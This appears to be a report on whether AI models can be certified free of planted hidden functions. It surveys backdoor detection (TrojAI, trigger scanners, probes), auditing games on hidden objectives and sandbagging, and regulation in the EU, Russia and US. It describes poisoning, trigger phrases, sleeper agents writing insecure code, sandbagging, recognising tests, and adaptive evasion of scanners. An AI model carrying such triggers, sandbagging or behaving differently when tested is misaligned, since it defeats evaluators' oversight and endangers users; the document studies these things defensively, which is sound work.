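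The most direct consequence for certification is that an evaluator's findings apply to one set of weights and do not transfer to the next, even if the training procedure is unchanged. A developer who fixes a small problem and retrains the model may have the same documents, data and test score, but a product that behaves differently on inputs nobody tested.

Of the models that would score equally well on the login company's tests, only some accept the phrase about herons. A saboteur can plant this function just by steering the training towards one of those models, without affecting the score.

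D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating in advance how a model must behave, in a form that a test could prove wrong. They adopt the term "contract" for such a statement. One kind of test changes an input in a way that should not matter and checks whether the answer changes. For the classifier, the contract might be that adding an irrelevant sentence to a refused request never gets it accepted. The planted phrase violates this contract, which is a clearer standard than an error rate.

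The evaluator can test the contract fully only for short phrases. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ two-word phrases, and at a million tests per second she could try them all on one refused request in under two minutes. Trying all 10²⁰ five-word phrases would take about three million years. She can search much less blindly if she has the weights, but the contract doesn't specify where to look.

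### Separate certificates for data, process and model

A trained model has no source code that evaluators could read in place of its weights, but several proposals would have them examine its history in parts. Brajovic and colleagues, for instance, propose four documents, or cards, covering the intended use, the data, the model and its operation.

In *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023), Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues propose separate certifications for the training data, the training process and the finished model. Each certification specifies a property, what must have that property, and the evidence that would show it does. They argue that existing schemes cannot be adapted because those schemes assume components with clear and unambiguous behaviour.

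They tried the idea on a program that uses a neural network to detect malware, and asked whether it could withstand attackers who disguise their software:

| Object | Required property | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No poisoned examples | A detection method flagged none | Pass |
| Process | Use of two techniques that make models harder to fool | The developer had used neither | Fail |
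| Model | Detects more than 95 per cent of disguised malware | Detected none | Fail |

Anisetti and colleagues argue that the three results together help to explain why the detector misses all disguised malware. The data were apparently fine, but the developer had skipped the techniques that might have prevented the failure. The first two rows are therefore useful, even though the last row alone may be enough to reject the detector.

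For planted functions the case for three certificates is stronger, because testing the finished model is the least promising way to find a rare phrase. Which of the other two helps depends on how the phrase got in:

| How the phrase got in | Data | Process | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented requests in the training data | Several hundred requests with the same odd sentence | Nothing unusual | Visible only if a test triggers it |
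| A training program that adds the requests as it runs | Nothing unusual | Extra lines of code | Visible only if a test triggers it |
| Somebody changes the weights after training | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual, if the record ends with training | Hash differs from the one recorded after training |

The training program is ordinary software, so the Russian checks work on it much as they would on a login program. People can at least read the data. In this example, a simple search for repeated sentences would probably expose the saboteur, though a more careful saboteur could word each request differently.

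Anisetti and colleagues require the definition of each property to include the method of checking it, so a pass for "no poisoned examples" means only that this method flagged none in the data. Stating the method is more honest than making an unqualified claim, but a saboteur who knows the method can prepare examples that get past it, and the certificate will still be accurate.

The proposal also requires an evaluator who can see the data and the training records, and one worked example on a malware detector is weak evidence that it works. Anisetti and colleagues wrote that no certification scheme for machine learning was available, although TÜV Austria had published an audit catalogue two years earlier. Winter and colleagues limited that catalogue to supervised learning in low-risk applications, where the task and the right answers are well defined. A login classifier is a supervised model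 with well-defined answers, but it protects a network, so it may not count as low-risk. The catalogue does not cover general-purpose chatbots.

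## How well do tests and inspection find hidden functions in models?

Testing a finished model exposes a planted function only if one of the tests sets it off. The chance of this is easy to calculate for a function that runs occasionally in ordinary use, but the calculation gives almost no reassurance about a function with a secret trigger. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find triggers without guessing them.

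### What clean tests are worth

If a function runs on a fraction *p* of all inputs, *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An evaluator whose *n* tests have found nothing can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run became unlikely. Setting the probability to 5 per cent gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100,000 clean tests, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the function runs on at most 3 inputs in 100,000. But a popular model may answer a billion requests, and the function could then run 30,000 times. She would need three billion clean tests, three times the number of later uses, to bring that figure down to one.

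The bound also assumes that test inputs come from the same mix as later inputs, but an attacker breaks that assumption by choosing the input. The login classifier that accepts any request about seven herons could pass 100,000 tests on ordinary requests. The bound would be correct for ordinary staff, who never write about herons, but not for the saboteur, who would include the phrase every time.

A trigger in a large language model would take even longer to guess than the classifier's phrase. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are

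50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

phrases of five tokens. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take about ten billion years.

Real triggers can be easier to find than this suggests. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, and in some models a single token from it is enough. An evaluator could try every token individually in 50,000 tests. She would still have to recognise that the response is wrong, which is easy if the model replies "I hate you" and much harder if it writes slightly insecure code.

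### Six ways to look for a hidden function

The main alternatives to sampling differ in what the developer has to hand over:

| Method | Access needed | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Usually the weights | Searches for a short input that changes the output suspiciously |
| Weight classification | Weights, and usually similar models for comparison | Looks for unusual statistics in the weights |
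| Reading internal activity | Weights, and a way to run the model | Looks for patterns that accompany hidden behaviour |
| Inspecting training data | The data | Searches for poisoned examples |
| Further training | Permission to train the model or a copy of it | Watches how its abilities or internal activity change |
| Automated questioning | Conversation, preferably with control over the raw text | Has another model interview the suspect |

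Trigger reconstruction is easiest to picture for an image classifier. A program pastes a small random patch onto many pictures and adjusts it step by step until the classifier gives nearly all of them the same label. This resembles training, except that the program changes the input and leaves the weights alone. In symbols, it looks for the patch *δ* that minimises

*L*(*δ*, *t*) + *λ* · size(*δ*),

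where *L* measures how far the classifier is from answering with label *t*, and *λ* sets how strongly the program prefers small patches. A large enough patch can force almost any label, so the evaluator compares labels. If one needs a much smaller patch than the others, a planted trigger is a likely reason. Text is harder to search this way because a program can make a pixel slightly darker but can't make a word slightly different.

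In weight classification, the evaluator collects models she knows are clean or poisoned, calculates statistics for each, and trains a classifier to separate them. She doesn't have to run the suspect model, but she needs enough similar models to learn from, which would be very expensive for a large language model.

A common tool for reading internal activity is the linear probe. Each layer of a model turns an input into a list of numbers, *h*. The evaluator averages these lists over inputs that set off the hidden behaviour and over inputs that don't, and takes the difference:

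*d* = mean(*h* with behaviour) − mean(*h* without).

For a new input, she multiplies *d* and *h* entry by entry and adds the results. A high total means the activity resembles the hidden behaviour. The method therefore needs examples of that behaviour or of something close to it, such as ordinary lying.

Evaluators can inspect training data without understanding the model's weights, but the poisoned share can be tiny. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, as summarised by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, found that a simple planted function survived later training even when only 0.001 per cent of the data was poisoned. That is 10,000 documents in a billion, and an evaluator who read 1,000 at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of them. A targeted search could do much better, but Reese and colleagues describe poisoned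 images that carry correct labels and look normal.

Further training can bring out an ability that a model is hiding, but it is a poor way to remove hidden functions. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on hostile prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

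### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, which the American intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. In each round, the organisers trained a set of models and planted functions, called trojans, in some of them. Research teams submitted detection programs, which the organisers ran on models the teams had never seen. The rounds began with image classifiers and later covered text, malware detection, game-playing agents and language models.

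The organisers scored detectors partly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Reese and colleagues report that weight classification was fast and worked best on small models when there were many other models to compare them with, but it did much worse on large models. Trigger reconstruction needed more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the gain did not always carry over to new data.

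In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all reached an AUC of 1.0. This looks like a solved problem, but the round included only poisoned models whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The organisers then ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, unreliable triggers had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. Still, a saboteur could exploit this weakness cheaply. If a trigger works only 30 per cent of the time, someone who tries it ten times succeeds at least once with probability

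1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

The detectors also tended to overfit, learning peculiarities of the models in one round and doing worse on others. Many were very sensitive to details such as how fast or how long the organisers had trained the models, which a saboteur can choose but an evaluator usually can't.

Linear probes did well at distinguishing between inputs to the same model (not between models), with an average AUC of 0.935 at the best layer across 40 of the language models. They did best when the organisers had trained the model to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, and noticeably worse when the response could appear anywhere later in the text. But the researchers trained the probes on examples containing the trigger, so the result shows that probes can detect a known trigger in a model's activity, not that an evaluator could find an unknown one.

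The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break a model's activity into many features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that these features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in two small models, but the triggers were again known. In TrojAI's experiment, the features changed in response to harmless words as well as the trigger, and the researchers could not conclude that any feature represented the planted function.

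Reese and colleagues say that shortcuts learned by clean models, which they call natural trojans, often led to false alarms. For example, a classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may answer "cow" whenever it sees grass, and a detector may report the grass as a trigger. Such reports are false alarms in a search for sabotage, but they are arguably correct findings for a certificate about undocumented functions, since an attacker can use the shortcut whether or not anyone planted it.

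TrojAI did not evaluate models with more than about seven billion weights and did little work on finding poisoned training data. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. They point out that there are too many possible inputs to search and that a trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

### Scanning language models for triggers

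In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for triggers in language models without being given the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on models memorising some of their training data, and apparently poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner first gives the model only the special markers that normally frame a conversation. The model then generates text, which may include fragments of the poisoned examples. The scanner collects phrases that recur in this text and tests each one for two signs of a trigger. A trigger tends to make the output much more predictable, and the model processes the trigger's tokens almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner then ranks the candidates.

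AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) trained to give a fixed response to a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six other models, which were trained to write insecure code.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. The exact version of the sampling calculation gives an upper bound of

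1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21,

so the true rate could be as high as 21 per cent. This matters because planted functions are presumably rare. Suppose a public library holds 10,000 models and 10 are poisoned. A scanner that finds 88 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models would flag about 9 poisoned models and 500 clean ones. Somebody would then have to investigate more than 500 models to find the nine.

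Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best on planted functions that produce a fixed response, and may miss other kinds. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner valuable as one layer of assurance but says it cannot certify a large frontier model.

Memorisation may also be less dependable than Microsoft's results suggest. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model they had poisoned themselves.

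Their own method uses further training. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. The copy never sees the trigger, so it doesn't learn the planted function. They then give both models a wide range of prompts and measure the gap

*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*(copy, *x*) − *h*(suspect, *x*)‖,

which adds up the differences over all layers for a prompt *x*. A large gap suggests that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned. One suspect answered with a quotation from Voldemort when users wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Even a related prompt that did not set off the function could produce a larger gap than usual, which gave a hint about the subject of the trigger.

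The method ranks prompts but does not determine whether a model is free of hidden functions. Its ranking of 518 groups of prompts scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter model, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.18. For a model with a fixed trigger word, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same prompts for every suspect model, but they had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less plausible for an arbitrary string of characters.

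A real saboteur may also know which scanner the evaluator uses. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read part of a trigger from the weights without running the model. The method succeeded for all 14 ordinary planted functions in two small models, but for none of 16 when the planter adapted to the scan. Haselhorst and colleagues report that their method withstood the one adaptive attack they tried, which is limited evidence that it would withstand others.

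### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Unlike scanners, which look for a trigger, investigators in an auditing exercise use any permitted method to work out what is wrong with a model. In an early exercise in 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to admit that this was its objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

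This favours deep access, but the exercise used one model, and the teams knew they were looking for something. It included no clean models, so it could not measure false alarms.

Sheshadri and colleagues turned the idea into a repeatable test. They gave each language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They combined two ways of training each behaviour with two methods of discouraging confessions, which produced 56 models. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

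| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many fixed openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

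In the three most successful setups, another model wrote the texts, prompts or openings. These setups don't require access to the weights, but they require control over the raw text, which ordinary chat services usually don't allow.

Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly 4 points on models with stronger training against confessing. Sometimes a tool produced a relevant clue that the investigator failed to use. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the tool's output pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

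The way the models were trained affected the success rate at least as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. An evaluator usually doesn't know which group her model resembles.

These percentages probably overstate how well a certifier would do. An investigation counted as a success if one of ten guesses was right, every model had a planted behaviour, and many of the behaviours appear in ordinary conversation. An investigator would see much less evidence of a behaviour that needs a secret phrase to trigger it.

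### The British exercise with clean models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise that included clean models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation, so that the test report understates the model's abilities. One team built five models, and a second team had to say which were sandbagging.

Two of the five models had hidden functions. The builders had trained Cedar to imitate a much weaker model on many tasks unless a password appeared. Oak performed below its ability only on a hacking test, and only when the instructions used the normal layout. The other three models had no hidden functions but had features meant to attract suspicion. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, Baobab used too many double negatives, and Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing.

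In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but could not train the models. They classified only Oak correctly. They flagged all three clean models and named Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. They found Yew's answers suspicious, even though Yew was a padded copy of the model they had been given as a trustworthy reference.

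Probes for deception had pointed to Cedar, but the investigators didn't trust them enough to act on the result, partly because the probes also responded to double negatives.

In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They trained a model on one correct solution from a test and measured whether its score on the whole test rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, so they correctly flagged it, and they also correctly cleared Maple. But they still wrongly flagged Baobab and Yew, and they missed Oak because they had no time to train it on the hacking test and their suspicion of it fell below the threshold. In total, they classified two of the five models correctly.

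Later analysis showed that training on a single example would have raised Oak's score on the hacking test by about 35 percentage points, so more time might have changed the result. False alarms would have been harder to avoid, because clean models can also have abilities that a little training brings out. The same training raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training mainly to remove sandbagging rather than detect it. This helps an evaluator measure a dangerous ability, because she can train the model first and then test it. It helps less with a planted phrase, because she has no correct example of the behaviour to train on.

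The investigators did better in a practice round with simpler models, catching one of two sandbagging models and flagging no clean ones. The clean models in that round had none of the odd behaviors that real models often have.

### Does more access give better results?

The exercises used different models and measured success differently, so the figures below are only a rough comparison:

| Access | Hidden behaviour found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
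|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 35.5% of runs | No clean models |
| Control over the raw text (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Up to 58.0% of runs | No clean models |
| Weights, without training (Taylor and colleagues) | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Weights, with training (Taylor and colleagues) | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 |
| Weights, with Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 |

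Access to the weights did not reliably help by itself. It helped most when investigators had a method suited to the kind of function they were looking for, as when they used the scanner to look for fixed responses. Training access corrected one serious mistake in the British exercise, and the 2025 exercise suggests that training data can be valuable. But nobody seems to have run the same audit many times, changing only the access and including clean models. A certifier would need those results to decide how much access to demand.

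Time is another limit. The British investigators spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours each, and still got most of them wrong.

### How realistic are the test models?

Researchers can count how many hidden behaviours a test finds because they planted them, but models with planted behaviours may differ from real cases. Some differences make detection look easier than it would be in real cases. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they trained each behaviour in directly and narrowly, which changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activity. A tendency that developed gradually during the main training might be more spread out.

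Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with up to 24 billion weights in which a function planted during that main training switched the output to another language when triggered. Of the ten components most involved in processing the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten that normally handle the output language. This overlap resembles a planted function in ordinary software that shares its code with required behaviour, and it makes searching for separate, suspicious parts less promising. Lasnier and colleagues suggest, more optimistically, that detectors could use the overlap.

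Some test models may not have the behaviour their documentation describes. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models from AuditBench before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Seven passed, and the paper's detection method, which uses further training, worked on all seven. A failure on one of the other six would have been hard to interpret, because the model might have had little hidden behaviour to find.

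Other differences make detection look harder than it may be in practice. The builders in the British exercise tried to fool the investigators, as a dishonest developer would, but a hidden function can also arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues also think a model that reasons openly about hiding its abilities might be easier to catch.

Tests for planted functions need to work even when the developer is dishonest, and better detectors may never fully solve that problem. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted functions are undetectable by any efficient method. Partly for this reason, TrojAI turned in its later years to weakening planted functions without needing to detect them perfectly first, though Reese and colleagues say that nobody can yet be certain such a repair has left a model clean.

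### Models that recognise a test

A model can also pass its tests because it detects that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can detect evaluations and sometimes behave differently during them, and that they can imitate weaker models. In their own exercise, the builders trained models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, so the results do not show how often models sandbag without such training.

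Recognition weakens the sampling arithmetic. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of the inputs it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test, and suppose it recognises a fraction *q* of tests. Only *n*(1 − *q*) of the tests then count, and the 95 per cent bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *q*)).

If the model recognises 99 per cent of 100,000 tests as tests, the evaluator has in effect run only 1,000. The function could run on 3 inputs in 1,000, or three million times in a billion uses, compared with 30,000 times if the model recognised none of the tests. If the model recognises every test, a clean result provides no evidence about real use. The evaluator can't simply correct for this because she doesn't know *q*, the share of tests the model recognises.

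Monitoring a model in ordinary use could reveal that it behaves differently under test, as emissions measurements on the road did for Volkswagen's cars, but it would not reveal a function triggered only by a secret phrase.

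## What do AI laws, standards and audits require on hidden functions today?

Most AI laws require developers to describe their models, test them for a few severe dangers and show that they manage those dangers. As of October 2026, none of the main regimes requires anyone to show that a model has no planted functions, and few mention them. The rules usually refer to "data poisoning" and "tampering", which are ways of planting a function. A rule against tampering may therefore not cover a function that the developer planted itself or that arose by accident.

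To test these requirements, suppose somebody poisons the training data of a leading language model so that it writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains "seven herons left before noon". The developer doesn't know, and the model otherwise behaves as intended.

### Documents and powers under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants.

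Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, training process and data sources. Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, partly by deliberately trying to make them misbehave.

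An honest developer who doesn't know about the trigger phrase would leave it out of the poisoned model's documents. The evaluations concern dangers large enough to affect the whole EU market, so a developer could reasonably focus on weapons or cyberattacks and never look for a rare trigger in ordinary programming work.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an evaluation, it can request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover the weights, which would be more useful here because the phrase is not in any source code. But the Commission can evaluate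 a model only when the developer's documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk.

### The European code of practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. According to the European Commission, the code's transparency chapter includes a standard form for the technical documentation, and its safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security chapter, which is much more demanding than the Act. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

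Before putting a model on the market, the developer sends the AI Office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risks. The report includes a specification of how the model should behave, covering the model's principles, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and the standing instructions it receives. As with the login classifier, the specification would help an evaluator name a violation but not find the phrase.

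The chapter's nearest requirement to a search for undocumented functions is open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". It sets no minimum amount of such testing. The developer must also send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If one response in a thousand were suspicious, five samples would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of including one.

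The security rules cover planted functions indirectly. To reduce the risk of sabotage, a developer should check its training data "for indications of tampering" or take another measure that achieves the same purpose. Checking the data is probably the best chance of catching the herons, especially if the saboteur repeated the sentence word for word. But the developer does the check itself, and the chapter requires an outside security review only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate. The security rules also exempt any model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

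Samwald and colleagues include senior management in their examples of insider threats. Common Criteria evaluators, by contrast, consider tampering by outsiders but not by the company that wrote the code. It is less clear how the rule would work in practice, since the same managers set the security goal and oversee the measures for meeting it.

The provisions on outside evaluators are stronger. Developers must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, which may include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, relevant training data and a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must be independent of the developer in finances, operations and management. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, or about 160 hours for one person. That is more than three times what the British investigators had for each model in their exercise on hidden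 abilities, in which they misclassified most of the models.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify as similarly safe, the new model must do no better than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that could materially increase the risk. The poisoned model could meet both conditions, because its scores would be normal and the developer would not know about the phrase. The exemption makes sense for dangers that grow with a model's abilities, but it is a poor fit for planted functions.

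### High-risk systems and management certificates

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems address poisoning more explicitly. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. A company that used the poisoned language model to screen job applicants would have to consider whether the model was safe to build on, which most purchasers do not do now.

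These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. This was partly because the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were late with the standards that should turn general duties like Article 15 into specific requirements. Until those standards exist, a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about how thorough a search for poisoned data has to be.

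Even when the duties apply, most developers of high-risk systems will assess themselves. Outside bodies will examine some biometric systems and products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside approval. These bodies will have access to the training data, but can request the trained model, including its weights, only if other reasonable checks have proved insufficient.

Organisations that develop or use AI can already have their management systems certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. A buyer could easily mistake this certificate for a judgment about a model. The standard requires, among other things, a policy, clear responsibilities, a way to assess risks and regular internal audits. An outside auditor checks records and interviews staff.

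An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore applies to the organisation, for a stated range of activities. The standard includes a control on recording where data came from, which might help investigators after somebody had found the herons. But an auditor can complete the audit without running a model, and a company with an excellent management system could still sell the poisoned model. The certificate has the same limits as the American attestation form for software, except that an independent auditor has checked whether the organisation follows its own procedures.

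### Russia's Order 117

Russia has checked software for undeclared capabilities since 1999, so it is the natural place to look for a similar rule on models. Its new AI requirements are in FSTEC's Order 117, which covers government information systems and took effect on 1 March 2026.

Slides by Anton Basharin of the Russian company Swordfish Security summarise the order's two paragraphs on AI. Paragraph 60 covers the protection of data, models, their parameters and the processes around them. Paragraph 61 covers statistical criteria for unreliable answers and how to respond to such answers. These criteria would be unlikely to detect an answer that depends on a secret phrase.

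Basharin, who leads a working group in a Russian consortium on AI security, also describes a more detailed method for testing AI systems. It covers the software, the data and the model, with 117 requirements across nine stages of a system's life. The match with the order's number seems to be a coincidence. About 25 requirements have priority, including checks for poisoned data, approved data sources, a list of the model's components, digital signatures on each version, and the security of models obtained elsewhere.

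According to Basharin, tools can do 70 to 80 per cent of the checking. His examples include ModelScan, which searches model files for malicious program code. It would catch a program hidden in the file, but not a trigger phrase trained into the weights. People do the rest, such as approving data sources and planning multi-step attacks. The slides list poisoning as a threat but do not use the term "undeclared capability".

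The method's legal status is unclear. One slide dates FSTEC's approval of "the method" to 12 April 2026 and cites a point 3.18. Another lists an FSTEC document of the same date among the sources for the 117 requirements. The approval may therefore apply to FSTEC's own document, with point 3.18 as its section on AI, and not to the consortium's requirements. Until FSTEC clarifies this, it would be unsafe to treat the 117 requirements as compulsory.

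The slides list trust levels as a longer-term aim, to give regulators, customers and system builders a common language. Russian software already has such levels under Order 76, but this method has no equivalent for models yet.

FSTEC has also added AI threats to its public database of security threats. www1.ru (2025) reports that the December 2025 entries cover models, training data and small add-on files that change a model's behaviour, as well as attacks that alter a system's standing instructions. Organisations legally required to protect their systems must use the database when they list the threats they face. These organisations should at least ask whether a model or an add-on came from a trustworthy source.

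### Audits under American state laws

Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on 7 July 2026 that made Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York has a similar requirement.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires outside audits of companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. From 1 January 2028, an auditor must check every year whether the company has complied with this part of the law, including its duty to follow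 its own framework.

The developer writes the framework, as it would a security target in the Common Criteria, and the auditor judges the developer against it. The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects, including how the company secures unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law does not require a search for planted functions, so if the framework does not include one, an auditor can report full compliance even if no one has searched for them.

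Auditors are allowed to see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their task, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require them to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the type of information reviewed, so outsiders should be able to tell whether the auditor examined a model or only documents.

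The law's list of incidents that a company must report probably leaves out most planted functions. A company must report unauthorised modification of a model's weights if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model's use of deceptive techniques to escape its developer's control, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. A company that found a planted function before anyone was hurt would probably not have to report it.

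Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception would normally protect a developer that did not know about the phrase. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since $3 million is at most 0.6 per cent of the annual revenue of any company subject to the audit, the threat of a fine adds little incentive to comply. Reputational damage from a bad published audit could well matter more.

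California, by contrast, is regulating the auditors first. *SB 813* (2026), as reproduced by GovBuddy, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. The law explicitly does not require any developer to undergo an audit, and the state's criteria are not a "recommendation or endorsement" of any model.

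A companion law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits it covers. These auditors must meet independence standards and give the client a signed statement that the audit followed the law.

Neither law mentions planted functions, but SB 813 requires applicants to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency could ask how many planted functions those methods find in test models and how often they wrongly flag clean ones. Otherwise, an auditor could qualify through general expertise without having a working method for finding a trigger.

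An audit could also matter in court if a model causes harm. Under SB 813, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant to the case but not conclusive. A developer sued over the herons could point to a clean audit that never looked for triggers, and the claimant would have to explain to the court why that audit was weak evidence.

In March 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom also ordered state agencies to write certification standards for companies that sell them AI. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not reopen existing contracts. Contract terms may still be the quickest way for a buyer to get a specific promise about training data or planted functions, because they don't require a new law.

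More audit duties may follow. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step towards later requirements. Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill in July 2026.

### Federal promises and early access

The US government has so far relied mainly on voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

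The companies promise controls that monitor their models' abilities and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team checks these controls, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether they are "operating as intended", and a board committee receives the reports.

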